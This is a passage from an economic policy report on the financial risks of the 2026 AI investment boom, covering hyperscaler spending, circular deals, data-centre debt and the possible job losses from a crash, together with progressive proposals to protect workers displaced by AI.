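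The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, peaked on October 6. The worst day of the autumn came on November 5, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 4.4%, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributed the sell-off to several worries:

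- Investors feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would delay data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk.
- Interest rates had risen since late summer, which made it harder for smaller AI companies to raise money.
- Investors already doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the spending.

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and by November 20 the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October record. Nvidia then reinstated Huang, and the index rose 5.6% in its best week since April 2025, according to Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). On December 4 it fell 1.5% after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. More stocks in the index rose than fell that day, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI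 stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), but the AI companies were large enough to pull the index down.

These falls are weak evidence of a bubble. Building permits, interest rates and Huang's job have little to do with whether customers will pay for AI, and the S&P 500 ended December 4 only about 5% below its record. The differences between companies are more informative. On November 5, Amazon and Google's owner Alphabet lost 2% to 2.5%, while CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rents them out, lost 12%. Its shares and those of Nebius, a similar company, had fallen by half or more in a month. The price of credit default swaps on CoreWeave, which insure against its default, reached a record. Investors were evidently much more worried about companies that depend on borrowed money than about those with large profits.

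### Spending and revenue

Companies with large profits do most of the spending. The table combines their 2026 plans, collected by Fitzgerald, with third-quarter results from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure.

| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
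|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | No comparable cloud business |

Together, the four companies' operating cash flow was about $26 billion less than their capital expenditure of just over $210 billion, so it still covered roughly seven-eighths of that spending, though the companies define these items differently. Alphabet's shortfall included a $5.2 billion European fine. But the trend is towards borrowing. In the Brookings study of how companies finance the boom, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School includes Oracle, which has less cash, and projects that the five companies' capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The credit rating agency S&P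 Global expects the largest spenders' free cash flow to be negative in 2027 as well and to recover only by 2029.

Critics often compare this spending with the revenue of the companies that make AI models. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, which is $68 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. The four largest spenders' capital expenditure this year will therefore be about six times the combined annualized revenue of the two leading AI companies.

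That comparison is unfair in two ways. A data centre earns money for years, so its owner doesn't have to recover the cost in a single year. Businesses also buy AI services directly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud divisions rent out computing power. Together, the three divisions had about $110 billion of revenue in the third quarter, up from about $71 billion a year earlier, an increase of nearly $160 billion at an annual rate.

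A fairer test is whether AI revenue will grow fast enough to justify the investment. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that $5 trillion of AI infrastructure would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about $118 billion. If that doubled every year, it would pass $650 billion in mid-2029. If it grew by 50% a year, it would take until early 2031. Many of the loans that Scherer worries about fall due in 2029 and 2030, so the difference between these two fast growth rates could decide whether borrowers can repay on time.

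J.P. Morgan's figure of $650 billion is too demanding in one respect, because revenue from other companies' AI services also counts towards it. But the estimate, made in November 2025, is out of date. Van Nieuwerburgh now projects investment of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, which at the same ratio would require over $1.3 trillion of revenue a year. The consultancy Bain, with different assumptions, arrived at $2 trillion.

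Recent growth is hard to extrapolate. Ramzanali put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue for all of 2025 at $17 billion, which Anthropic alone matched in the third quarter of 2026. Few large companies have grown so fast. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's growth slowed in that quarter. OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target. Two months is a short time, but a company that needs revenue to double every year can't have many such pauses.

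Anthropic has also promised to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $90 billion a year, a third more than its present revenue. A company that expects to keep growing quickly has good reason to reserve capacity in advance, but if its growth slows, whoever built the capacity will have a debt problem.

### Evidence of real demand

AI companies are short of computing capacity, whereas telecoms companies in the 2001 bust had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone was using. Microsoft spent less than it had planned in the third quarter because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Anthropic's $5 billion of spending on short-term computing also points to a shortage. That spending helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third.

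The cloud divisions are also profitable. Amazon's division earned an operating profit of $17.8 billion on $46 billion of revenue, and Google's had a margin of 36%. The 500 largest customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. They also find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which leaves a lot of room for growth.

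Better models should bring in more revenue, but they don't guarantee it. OpenAI's revenue stalled after a muted response to GPT-6.2, one of the best models available.

Some of the demand also comes from companies that are spending investors' money. Microsoft has $677 billion of signed orders that it has yet to fulfil, 73% more than a year ago. In 2025, OpenAI promised to make $250 billion of purchases from Microsoft, so it could account for more than a third of those orders if it has spent little of that sum so far. Anthropic's small loss is reassuring because it means that customers' payments cover nearly all of its current spending. OpenAI is a bigger worry because, early in 2026, it expected to spend more cash than it brought in until 2030.

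These facts fit a mild bubble, or none, better than they fit the claim that nobody wants the product. They don't rule out a severe bubble, because a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence that there will be one in 2029, when companies will have finished many more data centres.

### How fast the chips lose value

The boom's profitability depends heavily on how long AI chips remain useful. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and buildings and power supply make up the rest. At that split, if the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their plans, they will have to recover about $90 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years, or about $170 billion a year if it lasts three. Both figures assume that the buildings last 25 years.

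The increase of nearly $160 billion in annual cloud revenue would cover the first figure but not the second, even before the companies pay for electricity, staff and interest. The comparison is rough because some of the new equipment isn't running yet, and Meta uses its own mainly to improve advertising, so its returns don't appear as cloud revenue. Still, whether the investment is profitable can depend on how long the chips last, even if customer demand doesn't change.

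Profits are hard to interpret because they depend on how long a company assumes its chips will last. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years reports a cost of $10 billion a year. If it has to replace them after three years, the true cost was $20 billion a year, and it overstated its profit by $10 billion in each of those years. It then has to write off the remaining $30 billion at once.

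The progress that makes AI more valuable also lowers the value of old chips, because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. While computing power is scarce, owners can still rent out old chips because customers have no better choice. Once there is enough capacity, customers will move to the more efficient chips first. Older chips would therefore probably lose value fastest when their owners were already short of revenue, and lenders holding those chips as security would find them worth much less than the loans.

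### Who has lent the money

The Bank of England estimates that the big cloud companies (hyperscalers) will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Bonds are the visible part of the hyperscalers' exposure because companies have to report them. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the Bank added the hyperscalers' existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment to reach a total exposure of just over $4 trillion. This figure measures their commitments, and they would lose only part of it in a crash.

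The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called the financing of the investment boom "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Its main concern was that these arrangements link companies and lenders in ways that make trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also reported that the autumn's market swings had caused limited damage elsewhere and that the British financial system had been resilient.

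Other official bodies have given similar warnings. The IMF warned that competition could lower profits and cause a sudden correction in share prices even if AI works as hoped. In May the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the main economies, warned about private credit, citing its lack of transparency and funds' willingness to lend to weaker and more indebted borrowers. In July the Bank of England found that investors had also borrowed significantly more to buy shares (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). These investors may have to sell when prices drop, which could make a fall steeper.

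None of these institutions predicted a crash. Their warnings are useful because central banks have more information about the financial system than outside critics do and have little to gain from alarming people. But looking for risks is part of their officials' job, and parts of the system are opaque even to them.

### A circular deal, step by step

Nvidia and OpenAI announced the best-known circular deal in September 2025. OpenAI would install 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the data centres became ready. It was a letter of intent, so these sums were plans and not payments. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates give a rough idea of how each gigawatt would work:

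1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives OpenAI shares.
2. OpenAI, or a cloud company acting for it, orders about 5,900 racks of Nvidia chips at $4 million each, or roughly $23 billion in all.
3. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as part of the price and reports $23 billion of sales.
4. OpenAI finds the other $13 billion from customers, investors or lenders. It or its partners also need about $18 billion for buildings, power and other equipment.
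5. Nvidia's sales support its share price, and its investment encourages others to put money into OpenAI.

The chips and the sales are real, but Nvidia would in effect accept about 43% of its price in OpenAI shares instead of cash. That is a reasonable trade if OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough to make the shares worth $10 billion. If they don't, Nvidia will have given OpenAI a large discount that its sales figures don't show.

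Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is safer in one respect than the loans that telecoms equipment makers gave their customers in the 1990s, though progressive critics sometimes treat such deals as close to fraud. OpenAI would never have to repay the investment, so it couldn't default on it. The danger is in OpenAI's spending commitments to other companies. Myers West's *AI and the American Dream* lists $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave, among others. The commitments total over $1 trillion, about 20 times OpenAI's present annual revenue.

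When investors learned in December that OpenAI, a private company, was modestly behind its target, Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years. The news also contributed to sharp falls in the shares of CoreWeave and the chipmakers Nvidia, Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices, though Nvidia had other troubles that day.

### From a pension plan to a data centre

The loans behind the Meta data centre in Louisiana that Myers West described to the Senate show how private finance reaches ordinary savers. The project is called Hyperion, and Van Nieuwerburgh also uses it as his main example. Meta announced the terms in October 2025. The money travels roughly like this:

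1. Public employees in New York and Pennsylvania pay into their state pension plans, which have put some of the money into a private fund that finances the project.
2. A separate company, created for the purpose, owns the data centre. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of it and Meta holds 20%.
3. That company raises money for the $27 billion project partly by selling bonds to investors such as Pimco, a large bond manager that itself invests for pension plans and insurers.
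4. Meta rents the finished data centre. Its rent pays the interest on the bonds and the return on the funds' investment.
5. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can choose to extend it. If it leaves, the owners have to find another tenant or sell.

The separate company is a special-purpose vehicle whose debts don't appear as borrowing on Meta's balance sheet. Meta gets a data centre without seeming to take on much debt, and it can leave if AI disappoints. The investors accept that risk because Meta has promised to cover part of any fall in the property's value, up to a limit, if it leaves during the first 16 years.

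This makes Hyperion one of the safer deals of its kind, since Meta is very profitable. A similar loan is much riskier when the tenant is an AI company that still relies on investors, or when the chips are the collateral. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of loan a fund holds.

The direct danger to pensions from data centre loans is small compared with the danger from shares. A plan with 1% of its assets in these loans would become 0.4% poorer if it lost 40% of that money. If the same plan has half its assets in American shares, it lost about 2.2% on November 5 alone. Members of a state pension plan usually have a right to a fixed pension, so taxpayers and future employees would bear most of the loss. People who save in their own retirement accounts have no such protection, but they too have far more to lose from shares than from private credit.

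### Why the source of the debt matters

If savers can absorb losses on private loans fairly easily, the greater risk to workers comes from lenders that can't. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and $10 of its own capital, and regulators require it to keep capital equal to 10% of its loans. If it loses $5 on those loans, it has $5 of capital left, which can support only $50 of loans. Unless it raises new capital, it has to cut its lending by nearly half. A pension plan that lost $5 would have $5 less, but the loss wouldn't force it to cut its other lending.

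This difference explains much of the contrast between the last two crashes. The figures below for lost wealth are from Ramzanali, and those for changes in unemployment are from official statistics.

| | 2000–01 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| What investors had overpaid for | Internet and telecoms companies | Houses and securities based on mortgages |
| Who bore the first losses | Mostly shareholders | Banks and indebted homeowners |
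| Wealth lost | $8.3 trillion of share value | $17 trillion, or 26% of household wealth |
| Rise in the unemployment rate | 2 points, from 4.3% to 6.3% | 5 points, from 5% to 10% |

In the crash of 2000, the Nasdaq lost about 80% of its value and took 15 years to recover. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs. But the national recession was mild, and was partly due to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2008, nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs because banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgages and stopped lending when they took losses.

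The AI boom still looks more like the first case, because profitable companies have paid for most of it and shareholders would take the first losses, but it is moving towards the second as borrowing grows. Private credit funds usually lock up investors' money for years, so investors can't all withdraw it in a panic. However, many of the funds borrow from banks, and outsiders don't know exactly how much of that borrowing supports data centres. Ramzanali thinks an AI crash could resemble 2008 for this reason. The evidence so far makes a stronger case for better disclosure than for that forecast.

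### What is at stake for workers

According to Furman's model, building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. The construction and equipment have lowered the unemployment rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, or some 170,000 people. The rise in share prices has lowered it by another 0.2 points, so a fall in the market could threaten more jobs than a halt to construction.

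This seems to contradict a popular claim, which Ramzanali repeats, that AI investment produced over 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Such calculations usually count the full price of imported chips as American output, while Furman subtracts the imports. Data centre spending is still very large, at about 2.5% of GDP. By this measure it has already passed the telecoms build-out of the 1990s, which economists at the Economic Policy Institute had judged to be much bigger than the AI build-out.

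The boom has also displaced other investment. Furman finds that construction other than data centres and power is down 13% over the past year, and factory building is down 22%. Higher interest rates, which the boom has helped cause, probably explain some of the decline. If AI spending collapsed, rates would tend to fall and some other construction could resume. On December 4, AI shares fell while shares in several homebuilders rose, partly because investors expected cheaper mortgages. Electricians who lost work on data centres might eventually find work building factories, though perhaps in another state.

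A crash could be much worse than the reversal in Furman's model. If the seven companies lost half their value and other shares didn't move, about $10 trillion would disappear. At one to three cents of lost spending per dollar of lost wealth, the range that Furman and Baker dispute, households would spend $100–300 billion less a year, or 0.3–0.9% of GDP. Other shares would probably fall too. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the staff were modelling three scenarios for AI, including one in which a disappointing payoff drags down share prices, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026).

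If a crash raised the unemployment rate as much as it rose in 2001–03, about 3.4 million more people would be out of work, given today's labour force of about 172 million. A rise like that of 2007–09 would put about 8.6 million more out of work, and Furman's reversal would add about half a million. The 2001–03 figure is close to the 3.6 million jobs that would disappear if employers cut jobs to match all the time that workers report saving with AI. A crash of ordinary size could therefore eliminate as many jobs as the largest displacement that the survey data now suggest, and do so faster, though more of the jobs would return.

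The potential damage from a crash is also growing. In Furman's model, the build-out alone lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.25 percentage points at the end of 2028 if data centre spending stays at the share of GDP it is on course to reach by the end of 2026. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, the reduction is 0.35 points, or about 600,000 people. Those jobs are a benefit while the boom lasts, but workers would lose more of them in a crash in 2029 than in one today.

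## Proposals to protect workers from displacement

An insurance clerk who loses her job to software and an electrician who loses his when AI investment collapses need similar help: temporary income and then another job. A law that helps only people displaced by AI needs a reliable way to tell these cases apart, which neither economists nor employers have yet. Its drafters also have to decide what to do for young people whom employers never hired.

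### What happened when aid required proof of cause

The United States has tried this kind of law before. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank that studies inequality, describes Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports. Applicants had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. In the first six years, officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received.

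Congress loosened the eligibility test for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% over the next two years. Chinese imports may have eliminated 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006. Congress let it lapse in 2022.

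The aid itself may have worked quite well. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient or strict investigators, and found that those who retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten years. An earlier evaluation found a net loss to society, but it followed people for only four years, during the Great Recession. The programme failed mainly because it turned most people away or never reached them.

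Showing that AI displaced workers would be harder than showing that imports did, because imports leave a customs record. If an insurer leaves a post empty because software may soon do the work, there may be no record of the reason.

### Asking employers for the cause

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). The bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining for reasons "substantially due" to AI. The department would publish the figures and decide which privately held companies also had to report.

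In *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), Warner argues that good policy starts with good data. The national statistics support this, since they can't rule out a loss of two or three million jobs. But the bill went to a Senate committee in November 2025, and a page tracking it, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (wtfvote.us), listed no further action as of June 2026. A House draft from the Office of Rep. Horsford (2026) uses nearly the same wording. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take office in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

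The bill covers some of the lost hiring that payroll records suggest. Employers would report posts they had decided not to fill because of AI, provided someone held the post in the previous quarter. If a clerk leaves an insurer in March and the insurer abolishes the post in September, the post doesn't count, because nobody held it between April and June. Posts that a growing firm would once have created don't count either.

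*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, the AI policy research group GovAI's comparison of six bills, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. By early 2026, no employer in New York had named automation on its layoff form, which suggests the doubt is justified. The Senate bill also sets no penalty for a false answer.

One clause offers a way around this problem by letting the Labor Department request any other information about AI's effect on jobs. Instead of asking companies why they laid people off, the department could ask for facts such as how many trainees they hired and how much they spent on AI. Employers would find a headcount harder to misstate than the reason for a layoff. Researchers could then compare companies and estimate AI's effect themselves.

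### Limits on employers

Federal law already requires 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs, whatever their cause. Equitable Growth proposes incentives for employers to give longer notice, so that workers can start retraining before they lose their pay. Employers may object that they can't always predict layoffs so early, and an overly long notice period could make them more reluctant to hire. The proposal partly addresses these concerns because the longer notice would be voluntary.

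*A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs*, an essay on the competition policy website The Sling, proposes that a company with rising profits should owe dismissed workers a year's wages if it announces more than 1,000 layoffs and attributes them to AI on an earnings call. If this rule had applied to Block's layoffs in February, the severance could have used up most of the $800–900 million the company expected to save in a year.

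But Block could have avoided the bill by not mentioning AI, just as it didn't mention AI in its internal notice in November. The rule would therefore discourage AI-washing more than layoffs. The Sling proposes it partly to stop investors from rewarding companies that credit AI for mass dismissals. The rule would also make the Warner–Hawley figures less reliable, since a company that had to deny AI's role to investors would be unlikely to admit it to the Labor Department.

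Stronger unions could protect workers without having to prove that AI caused job losses. A union can bargain over when an employer introduces software, who gets retrained, and whether the employer cuts jobs by dismissing workers or by not replacing those who leave. The Economic Policy Institute sees employers' excessive power as the root of the problem. The fall in labour's share of income since 2001, which began long before generative AI, is consistent with that view. However, only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and unions may protect their members in ways that hurt newcomers. Contracts could reduce the harm to newcomers by requiring employers to take on a minimum number of trainees.

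Other proposals concern software that manages people. Chao (2026), in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, wants employers to disclose how they use AI to monitor staff, and governments to ban some methods, such as facial recognition, and regulate pay-setting algorithms. Some apps that offer shifts to nurses show them different pay rates and encourage them to bid against each other by naming the lowest wage they would accept. The case for these rules is based on evidence about working conditions, so it would apply even if AI displaced nobody.

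California's No Robo Bosses Act is the best-known state bill of this kind. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (Rinehart, 2025) similarly argues that another California bill was broad enough to cover spreadsheets.

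Legislators can meet this objection by regulating decisions instead of tools. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management, under which people, not software, would make decisions such as hiring, dismissal and changes in pay. The request doesn't oblige the Commission to propose such a law. The law would protect people from arbitrary treatment but would save few jobs, because a manager who has to review a list of layoffs can still approve them all.

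A stronger measure would be to limit the speed of displacement. Anthropic says it would support rules and incentives to manage how quickly individual firms displace workers, but only if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. It wants the rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Such limits would require an agreed measure of displacement, which does not yet exist.

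### Jobs or income

In March 2026 the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research asked Americans how to deal with unemployment caused by AI. *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026) reports that 54% chose "creating good-paying jobs" and 17% chose "direct income support", and that 49% favoured a special tax on those who profit from AI.

The wording favoured jobs because it compared a result that almost everyone wants, good-paying jobs, with a method that some people dislike, income support. The figures don't show how many people would still prefer a jobs programme if they knew its cost. In another Blue Rose result, which Chao cites, 58% agreed that the government's top priority should be funding new jobs and basic needs such as health care, even at the expense of technology companies' profits. So voters may not see jobs and welfare as alternatives.

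The Sling calls for a massive federal jobs programme. It argues that the Trump administration reduced competition among employers for graduates by eliminating roughly 300,000 federal positions. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) also calls for mass public employment, paid for by taxing AI.

Gene Sperling (2026), who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, objects in *On AI* to plans that would pay every American an equal share of AI's gains. He argues that people want to contribute through work, that workers bargain best when employers are short of staff, and that payments to everyone would use up money that could create jobs. According to Irwin and Brown, he would create those jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

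Sperling's main precedent is the New Deal. In 1933, when unemployment was almost 25%, President Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending people cheques could cost much less than employing them. Roosevelt chose to create jobs anyway. Sperling cites research showing that men who joined one of the programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

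With unemployment now at about 4%, not 25%, a huge programme would take many of its workers from other employers, including hospitals and schools that already struggle to find staff. Congress could deal with this by passing a programme now that expands only when unemployment rises. But slow displacement barely raises the unemployment rate, so the trigger would also need to count people who have stopped looking for work.

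Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer on welfare policy, thinks the search for new solutions is unnecessary. Americans already leave or lose a job more than 60 million times a year. He argues that generous unemployment benefits, together with child allowances, child care, education and health care for everyone, would make this fairly painless whether or not AI was the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that governments can't predict which workers will need help. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Special subsidies for displaced radiologists would have gone to a profession that is now more in demand than ever.

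Most of the welfare system Bruenig describes doesn't exist in the United States. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay benefits for at most 12 weeks, while most states pay for up to 26. At half pay, a clerk who had earned $1,000 a week would receive $6,000 in 12 weeks or $13,000 in 26. She might need benefits for even longer if every insurer were cutting the same job. Only 26% of unemployed people in 2022 had applied for benefits since leaving their last job, and the rules exclude most freelancers and new graduates.

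The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to supporting people through long unemployment. Americans who lose a job often have to pay their former employer's share of the premium as well as their own, or use up their savings to qualify for Medicaid, the public programme for poor people.

These gaps are reasons to adopt Bruenig's programme. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, from the workers' rights group NELP, argues that Congress can repair unemployment insurance without knowing how much displacement is coming. Universal health care would remove the obstacle that worries Edwards. But graduates with no earnings record would still lack an income unless Congress let first-time jobseekers claim benefits, as Denmark does.

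Sperling and Bruenig disagree mainly about how long people will be out of work. If the economy keeps creating jobs, benefits can support a clerk between jobs, and a public jobs programme may be unnecessary. If job creation stops, benefits would have to last for years, and Sperling is probably right that most people wouldn't accept them as a substitute for work.

Wage insurance would cover part of the lost pay when displaced workers take lower-paid jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers over 50, up to a total of $10,000. Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and below the age limit and found that the offer raised the chance of having a job by 8–17% in the first two years and total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The insurance also brought in more revenue than it cost. Wage insurance can work without proof that trade or AI caused a job loss, so Congress could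 offer it to anyone who had lost a job.

### Taxes and ownership

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Sanders's Senate HELP Committee minority staff, proposes a robot tax on large corporations and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. It also proposes requiring large corporations to give workers at least 20% of their stock and the right to elect at least 45% of the board.

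In an article published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart objects that nobody can define a robot. Factories use the same kind of electronic controller in fully automated lines as in semi-automated ones, where people still run the machines. He adds that governments already tax the profits from automation. However, Chao cites research by Acemoglu and two colleagues which found that the US tax code favours spending on robots and software over spending on workers. Congress could remove that advantage without defining a robot.

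The Economic Policy Institute has suggested a "token tax" to slow the use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies usually charge by the token. In the earlier example, a clerk handles an insurance claim for $50. If software does it for $48, a $3 tax would keep the task with the clerk, but if software does it for $10, the tax would have to exceed $40. A moderate tax would therefore mostly prevent automation that saves employers very little, the kind that harms workers for the least benefit. But it would also make AI more expensive for disabled people who use it to operate a computer.

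The shorter working week could encourage employers to replace workers with software. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same pay raises the cost of each hour by 25%. The clerk's claim would then cost $62.50 instead of $50, and software that costs $55 would become worth buying. Workers report that AI saves them at most 2.2% of their hours, far less than the 20% cut. Employers could absorb a gradual change more easily, but at the recent growth rate of 2.1% a year, output per hour would take about 11 years to rise by 25%. Workers would also have to take all of that gain as free time instead of higher pay.

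The Sling proposes a higher tax rate on AI companies' profits and compares it to a tax on pollution. The comparison doesn't quite work. A pollution tax makes each tonne of pollution more expensive, but a tax on an AI company's profits would raise money without saving jobs, because it doesn't directly make it more expensive for an insurer to replace a clerk.

An AI tax might not raise much from the companies that make AI models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to make steady profits. Bruenig doubts that such companies will ever take a large part of national income, because customers can easily switch between hundreds of competing models. If he is right, much of the gain will go to businesses that use AI, which would pay an ordinary corporate tax but not an AI tax. Casar proposes using AI profits to pay for a jobs programme, but a crash would wipe out those profits just as people needed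 the jobs.

Public ownership would give the public a share of AI companies' future profits without anyone having to predict them. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that would make every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales pay a one-time tax in shares, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported. The public would own half of each company through a fund, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates would be worth $7 trillion. A seven-member commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value, which would give everyone in the country more than $1,000.

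That would cost about $350 billion a year, enough to pay for 3.5 million public jobs at $100,000 each, including supervision and materials. The upper estimate of how many jobs AI's time savings could have replaced so far is 3.6 million. Sperling's warning that equal payments would crowd out job creation is therefore serious. A displaced clerk would get far more from a public job than from $1,000, though most other people would get nothing directly from a jobs program.

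The fund also has financial weaknesses. Several of the largest AI companies spend more than their operations bring in and could hardly pay a 5% dividend, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. As the owner of half the shares, it would also bear half of any losses, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear them, not the government. The public would not have paid for the shares, but if their value fell by half, so would the annual payment.

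Investors may also fear that a government that has taken half of their shares once will do so again. Sanders argues that the public is owed a share because AI was built on humanity's collective knowledge, but this argument about fairness doesn't remove the effect on investment. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and if a Democratic Congress passed it, it would still face Trump's veto.

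### Who would get help

| Measure | Does anyone have to show that AI was the cause? | Would it help people never hired? |
|---|---|---|
| Warner–Hawley disclosure | Yes, the employer | No direct help, though it counts some unfilled posts |
| Notice of mass layoffs | No | No |
| The Sling's severance rule | Only if the employer says so itself | No |
| Union bargaining rights | No | Only if contracts protect trainee posts |
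| Rules on automated management | No, but the employer must be using such software | They could make hiring fairer, but would not create vacancies |
| Unemployment insurance | No | Not under present rules |
| Wage insurance | Not if open to everyone who loses a job | No, because they have no earlier wage |
| Health care for everyone | No | Yes |
| Public jobs programme | No | Yes, if open to first-time applicants |
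| Taxes on AI | No | Only through what the money pays for |
| Public ownership fund | No | Yes, but with only about $1,000 a year |

Measures that compensate people for losing a job tend to miss young people who have yet to find one. This is a serious gap, because the best evidence so far of harm from AI concerns this group. A public jobs programme would help them most directly. Low unemployment would also help, since employers who are short of staff are more willing to train beginners.

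### AI regulation or general economic policy?

Few of these measures regulate AI, though the rules on automated management do, and a token tax or a limit on the pace of displacement would. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", and the left's proposals contain many more buffers than brakes. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, would not object to this. He credits institutions that shared the gains widely for the absence of mass unemployment from 1947 to 1973, when US productivity grew by about 3% a year.

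The choice between AI-specific laws and general worker protections matters to lawmakers partly because of federal pre-emption, which the Economic Policy Institute calls the biggest concern for states. A federal law that overrode state AI laws could cancel a state's limits on automated dismissal, but it would probably not affect the state's unemployment benefits or notice rules. General measures also avoid disputes over what counts as AI, and they would be useful even if large-scale displacement never happened.

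General programs are also fairer than help reserved for workers displaced by AI. Equitable Growth points out that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker replaced by AI much more help than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. But general programs cost more because they reach more people, and politicians may find it easier to win support for an AI emergency fund than for better benefits for everyone.

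Progressives who want to influence how employers use AI need some rules about AI itself, even if most of the money for displaced workers comes through ordinary welfare and employment law. Better benefits would not let a nurse find out how an app sets her pay, or give employers a reason to choose software that assists staff over software that replaces them.

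## Proposals on data centres, debt and a crash

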